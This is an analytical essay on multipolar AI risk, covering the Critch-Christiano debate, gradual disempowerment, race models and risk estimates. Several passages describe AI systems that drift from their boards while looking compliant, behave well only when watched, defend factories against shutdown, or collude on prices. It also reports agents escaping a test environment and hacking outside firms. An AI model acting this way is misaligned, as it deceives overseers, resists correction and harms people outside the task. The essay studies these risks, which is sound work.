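Jesse Clifton, who has worked on cooperation between AI systems at the Cooperative AI Foundation, agrees that people can leave much of this thinking to capable assistants. But overseers must still decide how to use the assistants in a difficult negotiation and which commitments to make. He sees little reason to expect the first powerful systems and their overseers to think clearly about this unless someone has done preparatory work. Timing matters because a country that makes an irrevocable threat this year cannot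 take it back when a better adviser arrives next year.

### The board that stops checking

Christiano asked where the Production Web goes wrong if its companies are aligned with their shareholders. In his view, an aligned company would automate, trade with the others and produce about as efficiently as they do. But if food and oxygen ran short, its AI systems should work as hard to secure them as they do to secure electricity. Long before then, an aligned chief executive would explain to the board what was coming.

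Critch replied that by this time the board has stopped holding such meetings. At first, the board holds regular "alignment check-ins" with the automated chief executive to correct the system's course. The check-ins slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law makes harder.

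Christiano called a system that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board really wants "a paradigm example of being misaligned". He took the same view of a system that behaves well only when someone can check. He saw preventing such behaviour as the central purpose of alignment research.

Critch and Christiano were partly describing different events. A board can knowingly accept faster but worse decisions because its rivals have done so, and an aligned system would warn the board and then comply. The process would then be harmful even though the system was aligned. But the Production Web ends with companies using up what their owners need to live and defending their factories against any attempt to stop them. An aligned system would hand over the factory when its owner asked for it, so Christiano has the stronger argument about the story as Critch wrote it.

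In a weaker version of the story, the board can still take back control, but doing so would cause too much harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how this could happen. Once AI-managed operations set the pace, everyone needs more AI to keep up, and eventually switching it off would deprive people of their livelihoods. An aligned adviser would warn the board early, but the board could avoid this dependence without falling behind only if its rivals avoided it too.

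One commenter suggested that the disagreement depended on how much work a check-in takes. If one team can do it in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned, and competition is the main problem. If it takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the system was badly misaligned and Christiano's description fits. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is closer to Critch's view, since it treats alignment as maintenance that never ends, while the group of people accountable for the results shrinks. But it also recommends investing in systems that fail gracefully when oversight lapses, which is work on particular systems and would make a missed check-in less dangerous.

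### How aligned is aligned enough?

Critch thought that Christiano was using "aligned" as a yes-or-no property. He preferred to treat it as a matter of degree, because research will produce ways to raise the degree of alignment and no guarantee of perfection. It is unsafe, he argued, to treat numbers close to 1 as if they were 1. One to the millionth power is still 1, but

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10^−44

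Taken literally, the formula describes a million decisions, each with a 0.01% chance of a fatal error. It assumes that the errors are independent and can't be repaired. There would be 100 errors on average, but if overseers caught and repaired 99.99% of them, the chance of getting through all million decisions safely would be about 99%.

The result therefore depends heavily on repair, which is the purpose of the check-ins. In Critch's account, small flaws become fatal because competition also removes the people who would have fixed them. It also matters whether the systems fail independently. If most companies run copies of the same model, the copies will tend to make errors at the same time, so there may be fewer occasions for disaster but also fewer sound systems left to respond.

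Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees but thought a single scale was too simple. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) gives an example. Researchers who want AI to keep people well informed may give models better access to the truth. This might slow gradual disempowerment, but it could also make models more aware of their own situation, which might make a takeover easier. People who worry about different dangers can therefore mean different things by "more aligned".

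A commenter offered a more concrete hypothetical, in which two mostly aligned AI systems cause a catastrophe. Each system gives 90% of its weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources. Each plays its best response to the other, and in the only stable outcome they compete so ruthlessly that the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

Whether this could happen depends on how many systems there are. Suppose, as an illustration, that each system's score includes 0.9 for human values on a habitable Earth, and that this part falls in proportion to the share of systems that grab resources. Grabbing adds 0.1 to a system's own score. With two systems, a system that grabs also lowers its score by 0.45 through the damage to human values, so neither grabs. With ten systems, that damage lowers its score by only 0.09, so all ten grab. Each ends up with a score of 0.1, when they could all have had 0.9.

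An enforceable agreement would save all ten. So would the alignment researcher's remedy of removing the 10% weight on resources. The same commenter also doubted that advanced systems would behave this way, because a system that chooses the plans its overseers would approve of has no built-in tendency to compete, and it should get better at bargaining as it becomes more generally capable.

Christiano also objected that companies in the Production Web adopt less reliable systems because these are more capable, whereas Critch had argued earlier that reliability almost entirely determines when companies release a technology. Critch answered that companies do apply a reliability threshold, but it is too low. They wait until a system is reliable enough to give its owner an advantage, not until it is safe for humanity when everyone uses it.

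### What it costs to preserve human values

Critch thought the deeper danger was that companies or systems whose only plan is to acquire more resources tend to outcompete those with other goals. Christiano thought this would happen only very slowly. He estimated that if the world saves 99% of its income on average and one person saves 95%, that person's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

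The loss is smaller than that if growth is proportional to savings. A person who saves a fraction s of their income then keeps this fraction of their original share:

10,000^(s/0.99 − 1)

| Own savings rate | Original share kept after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|
| 95% | 69% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 1% |

So Christiano's argument is stronger than he made it, provided that preserving human values costs only a few per cent of income. If it costs half, people lose nearly everything. Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny, but he thought that ignoring human values could bring a real advantage in the early years of a race between many powerful AI systems.

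People need a certain amount of food, however, rather than a certain percentage of a growing economy. Suppose a group starts by spending half its income on its needs and never spends more than that sum, while its rivals reinvest everything. After 10,000-fold growth, the group has about 50% of its original share, instead of the 1% it would have if it kept spending half its income. Most of the loss comes early, with the share falling to 55% after the first tenfold growth. This supports Critch's focus on the early period, but the group loses little after that. People whose capital brings in too little to cover their needs are much worse off. If wages disappear, they will use up their capital and end with nothing unless somebody supports them.

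Rising prices could undo the benefit of a fixed need. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) disputes the claim that growth will make humans cheap to keep, because people need land, food and energy, and AI systems may be able to outbid them for these. If these prices rise as fast as the economy grows, a fixed need again takes a fixed percentage of income, and the last row of the table applies. The paper is about AI that neither needs humans nor cares about them, so it doesn't refute Christiano. His aligned systems would bid on people's behalf, although a few unaligned bidders could still raise prices for everyone.

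Pausing for check-ins would also reduce a company's share by slowing its growth. A company that stopped for two days in every thirty, and so grew one-fifteenth more slowly, would keep 54% of its share while its rivals grew 10,000-fold. One that stopped every other day would keep 1%. If an AI system took an hour to make decisions that a board then took a week to review, the company would spend almost all its time waiting. The board would have to find a way to review only the most important decisions.

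Christiano added that such differences in savings would shift far less wealth than taxes already move from high savers to low savers. Countries with low taxes might slowly gain ground, but war can redistribute wealth much faster. He concluded that anyone worried about competition should think mainly about war and insecure property, and about the treaties that could prevent them. Critch didn't count this as an objection, because he had been describing harm from competition.

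### Can a production-minded subculture spread?

Critch then described how the advantage could grow without any leader choosing it. Cultures A and B both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture develops that prefers efficient business to human values, and its companies automate fully. Each change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it. A becomes more productive and begins to threaten B, but by now A's leaders have little power over the subculture, so B lets a similar one develop. Every AI system in this story is aligned with its user, and the problem lies with the users.

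Christiano asked why people who want only power would do better than people who invest just as much but want human flourishing. Critch answered that when members of B want more influence, the easiest way is often to invest in the subculture's companies or copy them, which spreads its values. He also drew on a suggestion by Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, that groups whose members share the same values may outcompete mixed groups because they coordinate better, and that AI may increase this advantage. It is easier for the members of a group to share the goal of producing more than to share all the values people hold.

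Christiano pointed out that imitation doesn't explain why the subculture was ahead in the first place. He also doubted that companies in the Production Web would cooperate in the way Dai described. Suppose the United States and China both make widgets. An American firm that gave its know-how to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold it, and selling it would also benefit the United States. Competition would therefore favour the firm that served its country's interests. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But their owners would want that deal too, so the example doesn't show how the companies would escape their owners' control.

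The Claude agents in Lee's pricing experiment are a better example of cooperation between rivals. But they cooperated by keeping prices high, which usually means selling less, whereas the companies in the Production Web produce more and more.

Similarity between agents can also hinder coordination. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that shared a record and could together complete up to eight jobs. Groups using the model Sol completed 6.0 jobs on average. They completed 7.25 when each agent received a different number, but only 5.1 when all nine received the same number. The different numbers helped by spreading requests better within each group, as the total number of requests for the main option hardly changed between these two conditions. Another model, Haiku, chose the same option in every condition.

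Dai's argument is more convincing when applied to many copies of one system that share a goal and work for one owner. An owner with that advantage might come to dominate, and the world would then no longer be multipolar.

Values could also drift without any cooperation between companies. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told 80,000 Hours in an interview published in 2026 that the resources needed to support one "legacy human" might instead run millions of virtual beings that seem more sympathetic and morally better. Supporting the human could come to look irresponsible. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*, he also discusses why alignment may become unpopular. Both are conjectures about culture, but in each case the trouble starts without an AI system disobeying its owner.

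### Would governments step in?

Shulman objected that power is concentrated in major states. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had combined economies worth more than $40 trillion, and China's was worth more than $14 trillion, out of a world total above $130 trillion. The AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. These states regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

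Shulman argued that if alignment worked well enough to keep a government's own AI from lying about a coming catastrophe, the government's leaders would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else. A handful of governments could then force a slowdown, because they are few enough to negotiate and rich enough to accept a large cost while staying ahead of smaller competitors. He thought reasonably effective alignment would remove most of the risk in Critch's stories. His argument would be weaker if AI let small countries or firms match the great powers before those powers could stop them.

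*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a later LessWrong post, starts from a more pessimistic view but reaches a similar condition. After discussing the question with readers, its author concluded that humanity could survive with several superintelligent systems if there were only a handful and a few governments controlled them.

Shulman's argument is most convincing for sudden and unmistakable dangers. Critch imagined a race to the bottom between cultures through changes too small to alarm anyone at the time, and thought such a race had at least a 10% chance of causing extinction this century. Another commenter compared the hopeful case to avoiding nuclear war and the pessimistic one to cutting carbon emissions, where governments have had clear warnings for decades and still put off much of the cost. A president may believe an honest adviser's warning that a trend will be disastrous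 in thirty years and still prefer to win next year's election.

A government that holds back may also lose its position. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that AI systems that don't prioritize gaining power are likely to lose influence to those that do, and that this may create a risk of catastrophe even if a system is aligned. Shulman would reply that the largest powers are far enough ahead to give up some of their lead. How long that lead would last depends on the same costs as in the savings example.

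### Aligned advisers that make mistakes

Clifton challenged Shulman with a variant of the Flash War in which nobody lies or knowingly gambles with extinction. Two governments hand most of their military decisions to AI systems they wrongly believe to be very competent. The systems sincerely recommend automatic threats of retaliation and persuade the governments' leaders that this is the best strategy. Something triggers the threats and war begins. Either it moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide that their best chance is to keep relying on the AI. The systems fight on until humanity is extinct or civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery.

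Shulman found it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. An AI powerful enough to hold that role should be able to forecast the danger and warn them. Clifton was less sure, because leaders might see a system excel at many other tasks and assume it was equally good at this one, and competition might rush them into using it before testing it. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Clifton added that if leaders did judge their systems accurately, it might be because earlier research on cooperation had given them good tests.

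This variant shows that an adviser can share its government's goals and still give terrible advice. Part of the remedy is still agent-specific, because each government can test its own system, though not its enemy's. If both sides were equally likely to raise a false alarm and one gave up automatic retaliation, roughly half of the danger from false alarms would remain. Removing the rest would take an agreement between them.

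### The argument since 2025

The dispute resumed after a 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, which Duvenaud co-wrote, claimed that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to keep humans from losing control. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* went further, treating this loss of control as the baseline even if AI is successfully aligned to a given user, because people will voluntarily hand over more and more power. It also describes long-term human survival after that as doubtful.

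One critic of the paper described a simple scenario with a better outcome. People own capital, and each has a cheap, attentive, aligned AI representative. These representatives invest as well as anyone else's AI, so people can keep roughly the share of wealth and influence they started with, even without coordinating. The critic still expected some races to the bottom. Industry might grow until its waste heat boiled the oceans, for example, but the critic thought protecting people through that period would not be very expensive. This is a low standard of success, since by the critic's own account wealth might be extremely unequal and most of the biosphere might be gone.

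One of the paper's authors called it a good objection that an AI aligned with one person would help that person avoid such traps. The author thought the main question was how hard it would be to coordinate. People might be fine if it were easy, but they could knowingly walk into the trap if it were too hard. The author also imagined a government whose factions compete to rewrite the instructions of its slightly superhuman AI, until the AI serves the growth of one power structure and everyone else permanently loses influence. The critic agreed that this could be an existential problem. But the AI in that case has no single owner to follow, so solving the single/single case doesn't resolve the problem.

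Ordinary people might also get their AI representatives too late. Another participant pointed out that someone with little time or expertise would face the legal teams of large corporations and the departments of major governments, which would also have AI. By the time advisers were good enough to make up for this disadvantage, the stronger side might already have changed the rules. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, doubts that the threat would cause huge numbers of deaths, but proposes requiring AI developers to give outside firms enough access to adapt models to different users' interests. If people need a law to ensure they can get an AI that represents them, technical success at alignment isn't enough.

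Critics also expect people to refuse to hand an organisation to AI if they can see that they will lose control of it. A defender of the paper answered that leaders who refuse will struggle to stay in power. A swap test could check this claim about a control loop. Accounts of gradual loss of control often leave out people's resistance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, describes one in which AI comes to run society without people ever challenging it. Aligned advisers would make a challenge more likely, since they could at least tell people what they were giving up.

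The problem is harder if AI changes what people want. One commenter noted that developers can train AI to make people fall in love with it, but that it is much less clear how to train AI to defend people against this, or whether they would want to be defended. An AI adviser that faithfully served its user's new wishes might have no reason to warn them.

### Whose wishes the systems follow

Aligning an AI system with its owner protects other people only when the owner would also be harmed or cares about them. Extinction would harm everyone, so Shulman's argument is strongest there. But the pricing agents in the earlier experiments maximised profit, as their owners asked, and customers paid higher prices. Aligning those agents better with the sellers would probably raise prices further.

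A company can harm its own shareholders even as it raises the value of their shares. A commenter under Critch's post gave the example of someone whose shares rise because the company is poisoning the place where they live. Shareholders may also be customers the company has locked in, or own shares in a competitor it ruins. In these cases, an AI system that maximised the share price would be aligned with one of the shareholders' interests but would harm others.

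A funder can therefore start by asking whether the people a process would harm control any of the AI systems in it. If they do, and they would lose little by stopping, single-system alignment may be enough. A price-fixing market fails the first condition because the customers don't control the sellers' software. An arms race between two governments can meet the first condition but fail the second if each side believes that stopping alone would mean defeat.

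## Estimating how much AI risk runs through these processes

Risk runs through a process if stopping the process would prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. By this definition, one catastrophe can count towards several causes, because it may require more than one failure.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, summarised the Production Web story for his newsletter in 2021. He wrote that failures of alignment and coordination both help make the story plausible, and that it would no longer seem very plausible if people eliminated either one. So all of the risk in that story depends on competition, and all of it also depends on misaligned systems.

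### When a catastrophe needs two failures

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total risk from AI is 10%, made up as follows:

- 6 percentage points need both an alignment failure and a coordination failure.
- 3 points need only an alignment failure.
- 1 point needs only a coordination failure.

Fixing alignment would remove 9 of the 10 points (90%), and fixing coordination would remove 7 (70%). The shares add up to 160% because the 6 joint points count towards both. Fixing both would remove all 10 points.

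Splitting the joint points evenly makes the shares add up, with 6 points for alignment and 4 for coordination. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, gives the same answer. It averages the points each fix removes when it comes first and when it comes second (9 and 3 for alignment, 7 and 1 for coordination). Critch suggested using this rule in 2021 to say what a good outcome would be "mostly because of".

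An even split is a reasonable way to divide credit afterwards, but a funder needs the 7-point figure, or 70% of the risk, because that is how much would disappear if coordination improved and everything else stayed the same. A project that prevented one coordination failure in a hundred would remove 0.07 points, or 7 basis points. A funder who used the even split would estimate 4 basis points and undervalue the project.

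However, other people may make progress on alignment, which would remove some of the joint risk first. The next table assumes they prevent a given share of alignment failures, whether or not coordination also fails.

| Alignment failures prevented by others | Risk remaining | Points that fixing coordination would remove | Share of remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 7 | 70% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 4 | 73% |
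| 90% | 1.9% | 1.6 | 84% |
| All | 1% | 1 | 100% |

As alignment improves, coordination failures account for a larger share of the remaining risk, but fixing them reduces total risk by less. A claim that most of the remaining risk comes from competition is therefore not enough to judge the benefit of addressing it without knowing how many percentage points of risk that represents.

The overlap also explains some of the disagreement in 2021. Shulman could be right that good alignment would remove most of the risk even if better coordination would remove most of it too.

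### Critch's estimates

In 2021, Critch estimated the probability of extinction through a race to the bottom between cultures at 10% or more. He expressed this as a price in an imaginary prediction market, where he would buy a bet on that outcome at 10% and sell a bet on a takeover by a single system at 3%, so he thought the takeover had a probability of about 3% or less. He added that both figures had fallen a lot in about three years because computer scientists were discussing the dangers more openly and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

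If these were the only two dangers, the race would account for at least 77% of the risk. But it isn't clear how to classify a rebellion by AI systems from several companies, which Shulman considered a substantial possibility.

By October 2024, Critch was far more pessimistic. Critch (2024), in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, put the chance that humanity would not survive the development of AI at 85%. This has two parts:

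- **Early loss of control, 35%.** People lose control of one of the first few systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), and extinction follows. Critch placed 28 of these points before 2030.
- **Gradual loss of control, a further 50%.** People keep control at first but slowly cede the Earth to AI. Industries automate until they can sustain an economy without humans, and pollution, resource depletion or war kills everyone. Critch placed 40 of these points between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths by 2050.

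On these figures, the gradual process accounts for 59% of the risk. Critch counted each extinction under whichever cause came first, so that the two parts add up. If people lose control of an early system and automated industry then kills them, that extinction counts toward the 35%.

A funder can't tell from that count how much risk each remedy would remove. In Critch's forecast, 65% of futures avoid the early disaster, but 77% of those (50 of the 65 percentage points) still end in extinction. If someone prevented every early loss of control and the rescued futures faced the same 77% danger, total risk would fall only from 85% to 77%. Preventing the gradual process would lower it to 35%. The two remedies would therefore remove 8 and 50 percentage points of risk, although the published figures are 35 and 50.

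The 50% depends heavily on one claim about people. Critch expects between 1% and 10% of humans to tolerate an economy that no longer serves humanity, and he expects the process to make that minority more powerful until it too dies out. Aligned AI wouldn't help, because it would obey the people who accept this outcome. He bases his estimate on conversations with hundreds of AI developers, of whom more than 1% and perhaps as many as 10% seemed comfortable with human extinction in the service of other goals. These are only impressions, and people's opinions about the distant future may not determine how they run a business. One commenter objected that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. The commenter thought it would be harder to get them to agree that the danger was real and what to do about it.

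Critch says his forecast of when AGI will arrive draws on years of study and more than a decade of private forecasting practice, but nobody else can check that record. His two sets of estimates show how much a well-informed person's view can change. His figure for the gradual route rose from at least 10% to 50% in three and a half years, even though the later forecast covers a much shorter period.

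### What other researchers think

A survey offers some protection against one person's idiosyncrasies. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, reported the views of 75 researchers on AI safety and governance, out of 135 they had contacted in August 2020. The researchers assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability of each of these scenarios:

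- One hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Several systems learn to seek influence and then fail catastrophically.
- AI pursues goals that are easy to measure instead of those people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future.
- Developments in AI lead to a war that would not otherwise have been catastrophic.
- Someone misuses AI deliberately.
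- Something else happens.

The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". But researchers disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of researchers gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. Their median self-reported confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The survey didn't list RAAPs as an option because it came before Critch's post, so the share of risk attributed to them depends on which scenarios a reader counts as RAAPs. Averages are more useful than medians here because they can be added. They were 15–18% for each named scenario and 25% for "other". Counting only war gives 15–18%, and adding the scenario about easy-to-measure goals and everything under "other" raises the total to 55–61%.

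In the comments, a reader used the survey to calculate that work on cooperation was about half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke doubted that the data could support this, because the scenarios overlap and some kinds of cooperation would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. The reader answered that weak estimates were better than none if nobody had anything more reliable. Both points are fair. The survey is a reason not to put the share of risk near zero or 100%, but it can't support much more than that.

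To turn a share into percentage points, a funder also needs the total risk. In a large survey by AI Impacts, a research organisation, the median machine learning researcher appeared to put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at 5–10%. Such surveys may have biased samples because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* points out about earlier ones, researchers who think the subject is silly may not reply.

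*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces several routes to catastrophe without estimating the probability of extinction. It argues that each step on a route needs its own evidence, and that blocking one route is weak evidence about the overall risk until someone has examined the alternatives. This is sensible advice for research, but a funder's decisions will still imply an estimate of the risk, even if the funder refuses to choose one.

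### Why institutions might stop serving people

These estimates would mean more if there were a convincing account of how the gradual route works. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins with two reasons why markets and governments serve people. One is that people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that markets and governments need people's work and cooperation, which gives them an incentive to keep people reasonably well off. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

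About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most people earn money by working and spend it on things they want, so companies have a reason to make those things. If AI does the work, people lose their wages. They could still live on investments or government payments, but a growing share of production might serve AI operations instead.

Governments depend on people. They tax people's earnings, so they benefit from an educated and productive population. They rely on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or let a government fall, and on officials and judges, who use their own judgement when they apply the law. AI could make governments less dependent on people in all of these ways. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and can listen less to their citizens. The comparison supports the argument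 about taxes, but Norway has remained a democracy with large oil revenues, so the institutions a country has before the money arrives probably matter.

Culture has also depended on people, so an ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harms.

Trying to solve the problem in one area can make it worse in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This replaces the wages citizens lost to AI, but it also makes them depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If they later object to how it treats them, they have less to bargain with.

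The control loop is again competition, among countries as well as companies, since a country that relies on people for defence or administration falls behind its rivals. Expectations also add to the pressure: if students and employers expect AI to take over a profession, they invest less in the skills it requires, which leaves fewer skilled people to compete with AI.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't afford land, energy or food. Critch's 50% covers only extinction. Someone who also counts a permanent loss of influence would need a higher figure, and would have to show that the loss was permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss as permanent only if people have lost every realistic way to regain their influence.

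### Would people resist?

Kulveit and colleagues describe many kinds of feedback that speed the process up, but *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that they leave out the feedback that would slow it down. People have often organised against new technology that threatened their livelihoods. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers were.

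The critique also gives a reason to doubt that the loss of influence would be global. The European Union has stronger worker protections than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over companies. AI may therefore spread at different speeds and with different effects, and a country that suffers badly could serve as a warning to others.

The machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, as the critique acknowledges, which makes the historical examples less reassuring. Kulveit and colleagues also expect unrest, but they think AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could help a government suppress it. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, because protesters have much more power while the government still needs human soldiers and police.

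Cautious countries may also eventually have to copy the others, as in version 1c of the Production Web. If they can hold out for decades, the process is not robust.

The critique concedes that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. It also concedes that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order, and that past societies' success in correcting course is weak evidence, since none of them faced machines smarter than people.

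Neither side estimates the probability that resistance will succeed, though this estimate can greatly change the overall risk. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI replaces most human work, a 50% chance that institutions then stop serving people, and a 20% chance that people cannot reverse this. Multiplying the three gives a risk of 8%. If someone lowers the last figure to 5% because of the critique, the risk falls to 2%.

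### Disempowerment in conversations with AI

Researchers have started to measure a different kind of disempowerment among current AI users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They considered a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs were inaccurate, their value judgements were not really their own, or their actions went against their values.

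One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, a fairly loose standard on so short a scale. The ratings mostly concern the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief in a plot against them, or write every message in a romance for the user to copy. The table combines the study's results with rates from Anthropic's summary of the research, *Disempowerment patterns*.

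| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column includes both moderate and severe cases. Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably a lower bound, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

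None of these rates is an estimate of the probability of gradual disempowerment. Someone can send a message they regret and still keep their job and their vote, and using AI wisely does not guarantee keeping either. The study's results would also be much the same whether or not governments still needed taxpayers.

Sharma and colleagues found some evidence of a possible control loop. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. If developers train models to earn approval, they may unintentionally reinforce disempowering behaviour, much as El and Zou's models picked up bad habits by competing for an audience. Even a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score.

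There is also pressure in the other direction. Users gave below-average ratings when they seemed to have acted on Claude's advice against their own values, although users who had adopted false beliefs remained satisfied. Anthropic also reports that excessive agreement with users has declined across model generations. But among rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause could be a change in the models, in how people use them, or in who leaves ratings.

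### Choosing a range

Combining the two surveys gives a rough estimate. A total risk of 5–10% and a process share of 15–60% imply that 0.75 to 6 percentage points of risk run through harmful processes. The upper end could be too low, because some of the misalignment scenarios probably also need competition, like the joint points in the first example. Critch's 50 points are far above this range. A funder who finds his reasons convincing should use his figure openly as a separate case, because averaging it with the others would let one person's forecast dominate the result.

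Some of this uncertainty could shrink within a few years. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of GDP, AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Falling wages alone would not show that people were losing influence, since they might keep it through votes and savings. A more informative test would be whether companies and countries that deliberately kept people in charge fell behind those that didn't. If most of them did well, the estimate should fall.

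## Interventions that reduce competitive pressure

A funder can try to weaken the competitive pressure behind an AI race through agreements among developers, laws that bind all developers, liability, taxes, or agreements between states. A small mathematical model from 2013 shows which part of the race each would change.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, uniformly distributed between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

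Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race. When µ is small, the teams are about equally capable, and cutting precautions is the easiest way to get ahead.

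Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its level by a tiny amount ε, there are two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, so it gains εse/µ.
- If it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/n, it now faces an extra risk ε of disaster. This costs it ε/n.

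Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, at se/µ = 1/n. This gives

s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en)

If µ is at least as large as en, the teams have no reason to cut and the risk is zero.

When four teams compete with e = 1 and µ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.25, so the risk of disaster is 75% and each team has only a 6.25% chance of building an AI that works. If all four chose complete safety, each would have a 25% chance and there would be no risk of disaster. But if one team secretly cut its safety level to 0.65 while the other three chose complete safety, its chance of winning would rise from 25% to about 60%, and its chance of building an AI that works would rise from 25% to 39%. The risk of disaster would rise from zero to 21%. Problems like this, in which each participant does better by cheating but all do worse if everyone cheats, are called prisoner's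 dilemmas, the term used in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know more about capabilities. If each team knows its own capability, weaker teams take more risks to catch up. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts its precautions when the second team is close behind. The table applies their formulas to several cases.

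| Teams | Enmity e | Importance of skill µ | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 60% | 61% |

In these cases, halving enmity does about as much good as halving the number of teams, or more. Knowledge always makes the race more dangerous than complete ignorance does. Fewer teams usually means less risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams can then make the race safer, because the weak teams take the risks and are less likely to win against many rivals.

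The percentages aren't forecasts. The model has one finish line and one irreversible choice, whereas real developers can have small accidents first and learn from them. It also fits a race to the first powerful system better than it fits the Production Web, where nobody wins and companies keep automating. But it explains why asking each team to be more careful may achieve little, and why a careful team would want a rule that also bound its rivals.

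### Agreements among developers

If developers agree to slow down together, none of them falls behind by waiting. In the example with four teams, an agreement on complete safety would quadruple every team's chance of success if nobody cheated.

In 2026 the leading companies came close to trying this. In July, according to Axios, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for a slowdown. OpenAI supported the letter in a statement that put the need for slower progress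 "at some point in the future" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

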